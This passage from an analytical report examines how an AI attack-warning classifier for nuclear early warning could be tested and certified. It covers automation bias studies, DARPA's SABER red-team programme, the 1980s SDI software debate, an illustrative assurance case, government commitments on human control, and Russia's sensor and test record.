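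Frequent drills can also make people doubt a real event. NORAD had an exercise scheduled for 11 September 2001, and when air traffic controllers in Boston reported a hijacking to its northeastern sector, the person who took the call asked whether it was real or an exercise. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the military response, because more staff were on duty.

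### The officer and the software together

An officer who works with the classifier may rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

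People changed their answer 23% of the time. Those least familiar with AI switched 19% of the time after advice from the program. The rate was 29% among people with moderate familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. A short course on AI might therefore make officers more inclined to follow the classifier, though the experiment compared people with different levels of familiarity and did not train anyone.

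Volunteers were also about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch when they read that the AI had been tested extensively, and the difference was larger among those who already trusted AI. The effect is small, but it came from a single sentence that gave no information about the program's error rate. An official certificate might influence officers more. However, the volunteers were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a trained crew might behave differently.

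People may stop looking for themselves when software advises them, which is a separate problem from whether they follow its advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people checked facts with help from AI. On average, the participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. In attack warning, the classifier would report "no attack" with high confidence almost all the time, so an officer could easily get out of the habit of checking.

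The combined performance depends on what the officer does in both cases. Let d be the classifier's detection probability, h the chance that the officer accepts a correct alarm, and k the chance that the officer recognises an attack that the classifier has missed. Then

combined detection = dh + (1 − d)k

Suppose the classifier detects 90% of attacks and an officer working alone would detect 70%. If their misses were independent and either could raise the alarm, together they would detect 97%. But if the officer accepts 95% of correct alarms and, after months of correct "no attack" reports, notices only 10% of the attacks the classifier misses, together they detect 86.5%, which is less than the classifier detects alone.

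Few tests measure k, although an exercise can do so easily. The testers run a simulated attack on the training consoles, force the classifier to report "no attack", and see whether the crew notices the missiles on the other displays. In another run, they force a false alarm and see whether the crew rejects it. Because the testers set the classifier's output in both runs, the red team does not need to know how to fool it.

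Under-reliance is also a problem. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it in the field. A crew could use a red team's findings to judge when to doubt the classifier, which is more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

### Exercises that caused alarms

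On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulated attack, usually described as a training tape, that had got into the live warning computers. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. After the news came out, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about the danger.

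In 1979, the officers could recognise the mistake because the false data had not reached the sensor sites. A more realistic exercise would feed matching data to every site, so officers could not tell it from an attack just by telephoning the sites. If that data escaped into the live system, they would lose this check. Engineers therefore have to isolate more realistic exercises more completely from the live system.

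People can also turn an exercise into a false alarm without any faulty data. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a message warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying it was not a drill. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, a night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill during the shift change. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the night crew, so nobody was properly supervising the day officers.

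The night supervisor pretended to be calling from the military's Pacific Command and played officers a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". One officer later said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it. The system did not require a second person's approval. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one.

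The other officers on duty heard the same call and understood that it was a drill. A plan for an unannounced exercise therefore cannot rely on everyone interpreting a message correctly. The crew's consoles must be unable to send a real alert, and a correction must be ready before the exercise begins.

### The Pentagon's AI red teams

The Pentagon has long used red teams against its computer networks, but its methods for AI are newer. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes Bastian as saying that nobody had a well-developed way to check AI systems already in military use for vulnerabilities. Researchers had demonstrated most attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and knew how the model worked.

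SABER is a 24-month programme to close this gap. After planning, its red team spends nine months on self-driving ground vehicles and another nine on drones, with four experiments on each. DOT&E is a partner. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to take part.

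Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives a formula for scoring the red team:

R = 1 ÷ (aP + bT + cC)

For the ground vehicles, P is the vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. If the weights are equal, P is 0.4, and T and C are both 0.5, then R is about 2.1. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack faster, so that T falls to 0.2, R rises by 27%. This exceeds the 20% improvement that DARPA wants by the third experiment, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

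The formula suits a programme that aims to build a better red team. Anyone certifying an attack warning system should keep the three numbers separate, because a state planning a nuclear attack could prepare for years and would care little about the cost.

SABER studies AI that, like the hypothetical classifier, classifies what sensors detect, and it excludes models that generate text. Its methods may therefore be useful for attack warning, but its results will concern vehicles that testers can watch on a range. Outsiders may not see those results, since DARPA must approve any publication. Bastian also noted that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, so a certifier would have had no official standard for choosing one.

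In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced that a red team had found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" in the proposed use of language models in military medicine, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). The models were to summarise doctors' notes and run an advisory chatbot. The total does not measure how often a user would encounter one of these possible problems or how serious it would be.

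The GAO found that by February 2026 that office had filled only three of ten posts for responsible AI (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete. In November the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*). Experts have urged the office to publish the kind of information it used to provide (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

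Red teams also need time, which they may not get under the Pentagon's current policy. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Under the strategy, the department should also adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. That deadline would leave little time for anything like SABER's nine-month series of experiments, though it would not apply to a purpose-built warning classifier.

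### Whether a red team can replace the real event

A red team cannot replace a real nuclear attack as evidence of how well the classifier detects one. Its members can only guess what an enemy would do, as can the people who build the simulators. The red team's false sensor data usually come from those simulators and contain the same errors. Participants in the exercise also do not believe that missiles will land in half an hour, as they might in a real attack.

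Testers cannot turn a red team's results into a detection probability, because the team's attacks are not a random sample of the attacks an enemy might make. The team may succeed far more often than a real enemy would, or far less often if the enemy has thought of something the team has not.

A red team can disprove claims that would never be tested in peacetime operation. If a manufacturer says that the classifier will detect any attack with at least 20 missiles, the team can refute this by finding one realistic simulated attack of that size or larger that the classifier misses. The engineers can then repair the fault and have a different team try again.

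## Writing the certificate and its limits on use

After the trials, replays and red-team exercises, someone has to sign a document stating how officers may use the attack-warning classifier. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued over whether anyone could honestly vouch for software that had never been tested in a real attack.

### The dispute over "Star Wars" software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied ways to detect and shoot down Soviet missiles from the ground and from orbit. Its software would also have had to give rapid and reliable warning of an attack.

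David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, resigned from the SDI's computing panel in June 1985 and submitted eight essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could trust the software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers would have to assume how enemy missiles and decoys behave, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of battle. An attack would also knock out some of the sensors and computers, and programmers couldn't know in advance which ones.

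Parnas had seen software cope with partial breakdowns only where engineers knew the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions applied to missile defence. He added that software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. In Vietnam, computers travelled in trucks with debugging notes on the walls, but a nuclear war would be over before anyone could fix the software. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he concluded that the United States could not give up deterrence if it could not trust the shield.

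Parnas also rejected two possible remedies, mathematical proof that the program was correct and artificial intelligence. He objected that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Engineers have since proved properties of much larger programs, but his other objection still holds. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody had a specification of a Soviet attack that they could trust. Artificial intelligence often meant copying the rules of thumb of human experts, and Parnas asked whether any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, since otherwise there was no expert to copy.

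The panel he had left reached a more hopeful conclusion that December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its members agreed that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles, which people trusted for two reasons. One missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's, so if 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80% of a large salvo to do the same. The country also has several kinds of nuclear force, and a countermeasure against one may not work against the others.

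The group therefore wanted a defence made of loosely connected parts, so that testers could infer the performance of the whole from that of small pieces. It estimated that tight coordination would improve results by only about 20% and would make the system harder to test. It also recommended extensive simulation, and continuing to check the deployed system by feeding simulated data through it. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* made a similar case for many small computers with separate programs. In a letter, McCarthy (1985), a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that critics had no basis in computer science for predicting failure. He also argued that simulated battles can be more complex and stressful than a real attack.

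The Eastport argument works well for interceptors, and it also works for the part of attack warning in which sensors detect launches one at a time. It does not help with deciding whether all the launches together are an attack, because that decision needs information from everywhere at once. The Eastport group itself wanted to keep "global situation assessment" centralised, and that is the classifier's main job. McCarthy is right about stress, since a simulation with 5,000 missiles would strain the computers more than a real attack with 30, but the simulation could still leave out the trick that makes the 30 hard to recognise.

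Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. Parnas and a member of the Eastport group both sat on the advisory panel. The office's report, *SDI* (1988), was closer to Parnas's view. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it faced a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a performance loss of at least 90%, a threshold the office acknowledged was arbitrary.

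SDI officials replied that the United States had already fielded military systems without complete testing, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence system. Minuteman fits the Eastport argument, since each test flight is a fair sample of one missile's work. Aegis is a less comforting example because in July 1988, two months after the office published its report, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's inquiry found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

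The United States never built the defence that Parnas criticised, so events did not settle the dispute.

### What changes when the software learns

Parnas's objection about specifications still applies to machine learning. Nobody has to write down what an attack looks like, but the training examples take the place of the specification, and for attacks they come from the same analysts who would have written it. Nobody is an expert at recognising a nuclear attack from sensor data, so no one's judgement could provide reliable labels.

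The Eastport remedy also becomes harder to apply. Engineers can test a conventional program module by module, but a single large model has no modules with their own specifications. They could restore some of this modular testing by training separate models to detect, track and count missiles, and leaving the final judgement to a short written rule, such as raising an alarm at 20 missiles. Somebody would then have to write down the number 20 and defend it, whereas a single model could contain a similar cut-off that nobody had chosen or noticed. Dividing the system this way would still not supply any evidence about real attacks.

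A programmer who corrects one line of a well-structured program can often work out what else the change affects. But retraining a machine learning model adjusts parameters throughout the model, so correcting one error may create another in a case that the model used to get right.

The Office of Technology Assessment listed the usual reasons people come to trust software, including long use, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences, stable requirements, experience with similar systems and a simple design. Software that detects launches can meet several of these conditions, but software that recognises a nuclear attack meets almost none, nor is it simple if it is a learned model.

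The classifier has a large advantage over the SDI software because a person can decide whether to act on its output. The office observed that with most trusted systems in critical uses, including nuclear power stations and autopilots, people ultimately trust a human operator. Missile defence would have left little time for an operator to intervene. How far a certifier can vouch for the classifier therefore depends on what the officer is allowed to do with it.

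### Warheads, reactors and aircraft

Engineers in three other fields certify equipment for events they cannot or will not stage in full. Each field has some real data or well-understood physics to work from, and attack warning shares only part of this.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the warheads would work. They take apart a sample of warheads, study how the materials age, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and check their computer models against the old test records. They also compare the margin for error with the uncertainty. Suppose the first stage of a warhead must release at least 8 units of energy to set off the second, and the calculations predict 10, give or take 1. Then

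margin ÷ uncertainty = (10 − 8) ÷ 1 = 2

A ratio well above 1 is reassuring, and a ratio that falls from year to year is a reason to act. Testers of the classifier can do the same calculation for a missile plume by comparing its brightness with the least that the sensor can detect. They cannot do it for recognising an attack, because no physical quantity distinguishes an attack from other events. The laboratories also have records of the full event, and no adversary alters their materials to deceive them. Their most transferable practice is checking each year whether the old evidence still applies to a system that has aged or changed.

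Reactor engineers work out how accidents could develop by tracing chains of failures. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, and the emergency cooling independently fails once in 1,000 attempts, the two together damage the core once in a million years. The failure rates for pumps and valves come from long experience with real ones. Between 1978 and 1985, engineers in Idaho also cut the cooling of a small test reactor to check their calculations.

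Nuclear accidents have exposed errors in the theory of reactor safety. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so failures that had seemed separate had the same cause. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The American safety guideline is no more than one per 10,000.

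This method suits false alarms caused by equipment. Engineers could have used it to trace how a faulty chip might send a false message, as one did in 1980. They also have failure rates for chips and cables. The method is much weaker for missed attacks, because an enemy does not choose at random which sensor to disable. Also, no missed attack has exposed the wrong assumptions in the analysis, as the Fukushima accident did for nuclear power plants.

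Aircraft makers cannot show by testing alone that their aircraft meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and the number of backups, and support the calculation with ground tests, flight tests and decades of airline service. For software they rely on careful development, the substitute that Littlewood and Strigini objected to.

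The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an argument can go wrong. One of its programs could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would counter a mistaken activation within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Exercises with forced outputs can check the equivalent assumption about warning officers. But airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a serious fault in an aircraft tends to be discovered, even if only through fatal crashes, while a flaw in the classifier's ability to detect nuclear attacks could stay hidden for its whole service life.

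### A model assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use, with the evidence and assumptions for each step. Its main benefit for attack warning is that the writer has to separate what testers measured from what they assumed. Here is a short one for the hypothetical classifier. All the results are invented, and the limits are at 95% confidence.

| Status | Claim | Evidence | What the claim depends on |
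|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | It registers at least 99.9% of launches like those in the archive | 2,995 recorded launches that developers had not seen, none missed | Working sensors, familiar missile types |
| Supported | It raises no more than about one false alarm a year in peacetime | Three years of shadow operation without one | The same model, threshold, sensors and message software |
| Supported | Checks stop at least 99% of corrupted alarm messages | 299 messages that testers altered, none let through | Faults of the kinds the testers tried |
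| Assumed | It reports at least 99% of attacks with 20 or more missiles within three minutes | 299 simulated attacks from as many scenario families, none missed | The analysts' scenarios resemble a real attack |
| Assumed | It raises no more false alarms in a crisis than in peacetime | Recordings of a few regional wars | The next crisis resembles them |
| Assumed | Crews notice when its output is wrong | Exercises with forced errors | Crews behave the same way when they expect no test |
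| No evidence | It detects an attack of a kind that no analyst foresaw | None | – |
| No evidence | It can tell a nuclear attack from a conventional one before the first explosion | None | – |
| No evidence | An alarm has a stated chance of being real | None from testing | A base rate that somebody has to choose |

The certificate should name a person who is responsible for each assumption and can explain it. It should also state when it lapses, for example when engineers retrain the model, when a new satellite enters service, or after a year without review. It should include the results of any trials the classifier failed.

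An assurance case can turn into paperwork that supports a decision somebody has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had done poor work and missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People could easily make the same mistake with a warning system by treating decades without a nuclear war as proof that it works. One precaution is to have a separate team attack the written argument, as a red team attacks the software.

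### Limits for three roles

Some uses of the classifier need only the supported claims, while others also need the assumed ones. A little arithmetic with odds shows which. (If an attack has a one in 100 chance, the odds are 1 to 99.) Let d be the chance that the classifier raises an alarm during a half-hour in which an attack is under way, and q the chance that it does so in a half-hour without one. Then

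- odds after an alarm = odds before × d ÷ q
- odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − q)

A year has 17,520 half-hours, so one false alarm a year makes q about 1 in 17,520. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17,300 if d is 99% and by 8,760 if d is 50%, so even a large error in the detection probability changes the result only by a factor of two. Silence divides the odds by about 100 if d is 99%, but only by two if d is 50%. Since testers cannot establish d for real attacks, an officer can treat an alarm as evidence of an attack but should never treat silence as reassurance.

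The supported claims are enough to let the classifier alert an analyst, provided the analyst keeps reviewing launches that it hasn't flagged. The threshold can be low because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, the classifier would raise about 50 false alarms a year, or one a week. Managers should not cut the number of analysts even if the classifier seems to be doing well, since they would then be relying on the absence of an alarm.

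A commander advised by the software has only minutes to decide and may have no time to check its reasoning. The screen should show what the classifier has registered, such as the number of missiles, their headings and the sensors that picked them up. It should not show a probability of attack, because that figure would depend on someone's assumption about how likely an attack was beforehand. It should also not show a green light for "no attack". The certificate should require confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle before anyone treats the alarm as more than a reason to investigate. It should also require an "unfamiliar" message when the data fall outside the range that testers tried, though such messages are unreliable.

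**Triggering a response.** Here the classifier's output causes an action directly. Let C be the harm of acting on a false alarm and B the benefit of acting promptly on a real one. Acting makes sense only if the probability p that the alarm is real satisfies

p > C ÷ (C + B)

With one false alarm a year and a one in 100 annual chance of attack, the probability p that an alarm is real is about 1%. Suppose the alarm automatically calls in extra staff, and the benefit of having them early in a real attack is 1,000 times the harm of calling them in for nothing. The automatic call is then justified because p is above the threshold of 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. For a nuclear launch, suppose that starting a war by mistake is 99 times as bad as responding late to a real attack. Then p would have to exceed 99%, and no shadow trial could last long enough to demonstrate that it does.

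Starting bomber engines, as American crews did in June 1980, lies between these cases. It is reversible, but an adversary may see it and respond. A cautious certificate would allow automatic actions only if they use few resources, are reversible and are invisible to the other side, such as saving more data, pointing a second sensor at the launch site or telephoning the next shift. It would rule out any automatic step towards using nuclear weapons.

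### What governments have promised about human control

Governments have made several similar promises, but each covers a different part of the process, so the wording matters for warning software.

| Commitment | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use |
| China and the United States, 16 November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
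| American, British and French policy since 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

The provision in the American act is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi affirmed human control of the decision itself when they met in Peru in November 2024. A classifier could give a president a false warning of a missile attack without breaking either commitment, because a human would still decide and other humans would still carry out the order. The wording about "informing" does cover the classifier, since few things inform such a decision more than a warning of attack. But it requires only that a human be involved,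 and that person could just forward the classifier's output.

The UN General Assembly made the broadest demand in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that AI will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use, and to tell other countries how they carry out those policies. It acknowledged that AI systems can malfunction and give misleading outputs, but did not ask for any testing standard.

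The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school. Some of these states may still accept human control, since the Assembly quoted French and British policy with approval even though both countries voted no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) had warned that fear of falling behind might push the five long-established nuclear powers into adopting systems whose reliability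 is "yet to be verified".

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of these weapons because of the risks of AI. The nuclear powers did not attend the conference, so the call does not bind any state that operates them.

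Britain has more detailed rules for military AI in general. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, it promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it uses AI in its strategic systems. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, which covers systems from development through use. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. The ministry's principles also require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

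The word "demonstrably" would make an attack-warning classifier hard to certify. A British certifier could demonstrate that the classifier registers launches reliably, but not that it recognises nuclear attacks. To comply honestly, the certifier would have to certify it as a launch-detection aid and leave any claim about recognising nuclear attacks out of the certificate.

### Whether an imperfect classifier could beat a tired officer

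Supporters of AI in early warning can fairly object that this approach compares the classifier with an ideal, when the real alternative is today's software and a crew that may be at the end of a night shift. Nobody has measured how well that combination would detect a nuclear attack either. If the classifier makes fewer mistakes, keeping it out of the warning centre is also dangerous.

In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when the risk of nuclear use is greatest. He also warns that its weaknesses, if unaddressed, could raise that risk "subtly and without warning". The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, suggests that AI could reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks AI could speed up warning and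 help characterise an attack, but doubts that fighting a nuclear war at machine speed would benefit anyone.

A faster alarm is an advantage only if people use the extra minutes to think. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, accepts that AI could identify threats more accurately but fears that fast processing will shorten the time for deliberation, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). A certificate could help by requiring that a faster alarm not make any later deadline earlier.

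Testers could settle much of the argument by having crews work through replayed shifts in a separate centre, some with the existing system alone and some with the classifier added. Half the sessions would come at the end of a real night shift. The replays would contain ordinary launches, ambiguous events from the archive and a few simulated attacks. Testers would record how often each crew raised a false alarm, how often it missed an attack and how long it took. They would also score the classifier alone to find out whether the officers improved on its results.

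It is feasible to test whether the classifier reduces false alarms. If crews wrongly escalate 10% of ambiguous events without the classifier and 5% with it, the trial needs roughly 430 events in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if the same crews keep making the same mistakes. Different crews can judge the same events with and without the classifier, so one set of events can serve both conditions. In 1979 American officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America, and at that rate about six years would supply enough events.

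Live data can add to this. During shadow operation, testers could list every harmless event on which the classifier and the duty crew disagreed. If there were 20 such events and the classifier was right on at least 15, the result would be hard to attribute to luck, because two equally accurate judges would split that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

The comparison of missed attacks is less reliable. If the classifier learned from the same simulator that produces the test attacks, it has an unfair advantage over the officers, so the attacks should come from a second, independent simulator. Officers should also receive the political news they would have on a real shift, because a trial that showed them only sensor data would leave out the kind of reasoning that Petrov used in 1983. Even a fair trial would compare the classifier and the officers only on attacks that somebody had imagined.

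If crews with the classifier raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer simulated attacks, there would be a good case for giving it to crews as an aid, even though nobody would know its detection rate in a real attack. If they raised fewer false alarms but missed more simulated attacks, someone would have to decide how many avoided false alarms justify one more missed attack. A third group of crews should use the classifier for several months and then work a shift without it, because an attacker might disable the software first. Crews who had grown used to it might then do worse than crews who had never had it.

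## Judging the test capacity of weaker nuclear powers

To compare crews with and without a classifier, testers need years of sensor records, spare consoles and independence from the developer. The United States still has all three, despite the cuts to its test office. Outside analysts have much more difficulty judging whether Russia, North Korea, Pakistan or India could test an attack-warning classifier, because these governments publish little about their warning systems and even less about how they test them. No public evidence establishes that any of the four uses a learned classifier for warning, so analysts can judge only whether each could test one.

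Russia belongs in this group because of its warning system, not its weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts its military stockpile at about 4,400 warheads. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) puts Pakistan's total at about 170.

### A checklist for outsiders

| What the state needs | What testers use it for | What an outsider might find |
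|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors that yield data | Replays and shadow operation | Satellite orbits, photographs of radar sites |
| Launches to observe, its own and foreign | Trials of detection and tracking | Announcements, reports from neighbours' radars |
| Instrumented ranges | The true path of each missile | Tracking ships, radars near launch and impact areas |
| Computing and simulation | Simulated attacks | Research papers, purchases |
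| A tester independent of the developer | Results that the developer cannot edit | Laws, named offices, published reports |
| Red teams | Finding weaknesses before an enemy does | Accounts of exercises |
| Freedom to report failure | Getting faults to people who can fix them | Failures that officials admitted unprompted |

Outsiders can partly check the first three from photographs and orbits, but the other four happen indoors. A count of a country's radars can also mislead, because a country without infrared satellites cannot confirm a radar report with a second kind of sensor and so collects only one kind of test data.

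Finding no public mention of an item is stronger evidence that it is missing in an open country than in a secretive one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a state has a red team for its warning software. If the state is open and would publicise such a team nine times out of ten, finding no mention of one lowers the probability to 9%. If the state is secretive and would publicise it one time in 20, the probability falls only to 49%. Secrecy hides good testing as well as bad. The Pentagon's testing continued after its test reports disappeared from its website in 2025.

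Kristensen and colleagues are most confident in their estimates of nuclear forces for the United States, Britain and France, less confident for Russia, and least confident for China, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. They also warn that reports often cite each other in a circle, so a claim that appears in five places may have only one source.

### Russia's satellites and radars

Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Russia might use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack. If testers overstated how reliable the warning software was, leaders could mistake a false alarm for such data.

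Russia has launched six of its current Tundra warning satellites since 2015. According to *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, four working satellites can probably watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

Nobody outside Russia is sure how many of its early-warning satellites work. In December 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) concluded from orbital data that perhaps only one did, down from three in March. The other two seemed to have stopped making the regular manoeuvres that keep a satellite in its intended orbit. Days later, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026) partly withdrew that conclusion. Other observers had pointed out that the four newest satellites still reached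 the highest points of their orbits over much the same longitudes, and that all four had begun drifting west together, as if on command. One observer had also picked up normal radio activity. The older Soviet-designed satellites had to hold precise positions because they looked for missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they can tolerate more drift.

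Podvig still had doubts about the satellites' health. An analyst who had read only the December post might have written "absent" in the checklist when the right entry was "unknown".

Russia relies less on satellites than the United States does, so losing some would do less harm to its attack warning. The loss could harm testing more than warning, because hours without a working satellite don't count towards the classifier's false-alarm record, and testers can't use recordings from one satellite to see how the software would combine reports from four.

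The radars are easier to count. Podvig's site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists 15 dedicated warning radars at 11 sites as operational, including two at Armavir in southern Russia. But its August 2026 update, *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), says that Ukrainian drones apparently damaged both Armavir radars on 23 May 2024 and that it is not known whether they are working again. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, with unknown results. If Russian engineers kept the data from Armavir, they have a rare record of a warning network losing sensors to an enemy attack, which simulator builders would otherwise have to imagine.

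### Few launches and unreliable reports

Russia launches few long-range missiles. In an exercise on 22 October 2025, it fired one from the Plesetsk cosmodrome and one from a submarine, according to the state news agency TASS. Post titles on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) also mention a failed launch in November, another attempt in December and a possible submarine launch in June, bringing the year's total to between three and five. The 2026 titles (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2026) include three long-range launches or attempts between May and September, not counting any during exercises.

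Detecting five launches out of five would show, at 95% confidence, only that a sensor's detection probability is at least 55%. At five launches a year, reaching the 299 consecutive successes needed to claim 99% would take about 60 years. Russian sensors also observe space launches and other countries' tests, which would help with detection but less with tracking warheads.

Russia has good missile test ranges. Missiles launched from Plesetsk fly about 5,700 kilometres to the Kura range on the Pacific coast. A new range at Severo-Yeniseysky may be ready, though nobody has seen Russia use it. Russia has also long fired missiles into the Sary-Shagan range in Kazakhstan, but it may eventually lose that range because Kazakhstan has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which requires members to close or convert facilities related to those weapons.

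Official accounts of these tests are unreliable. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, flew successfully in April 2022. A test in February 2023 probably failed, and another in September 2024 badly damaged its silo. Foundation for Strategic Research's *Launches updates* (2026) also attributes a failure on 28 November 2025 to the Sarmat. Yet in November 2022, after a single successful flight, the head of the design bureau said the missile was in serial production. A year later TASS reported, apparently wrongly, that the first regiment was on trial duty. The next known successful flight was on 12 May 2026, and analysts disagree about where the missile was launched. Kristensen and colleagues say Plesetsk, while Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* reports that analysts using published safety warnings thought it was probably Dombarovsky, near Kazakhstan.

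The R-36M2, an older heavy missile, shows a different weakness. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) found no flight test of it after 2013, although the youngest missiles are more than 33 years old. Podvig suspects that their silos are empty. If the silos do hold missiles, he points out, nobody can know without testing them how many would still start.

Russian military bloggers use the phrase "beautiful reports" for false good news that officers send to their superiors, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 9, 2026* (2026). The evidence is about front-line units in Ukraine, so it doesn't prove that people who test warning systems do the same. But hiding even some failures would make test statistics unreliable. A classifier that misses 2% of attacks has a 13% chance of passing 100 trials without a miss. If staff report only half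 the misses, the chance that the record shows none rises to 37%.

Russian weapons go through military trials before they enter service, but the public record doesn't show how independent the testers are. Formal acceptance is also weak evidence that a system is reliable, since the Soviet military accepted its early-warning satellite system only months before that system gave a false alarm in 1983.

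### North Korea's many launches

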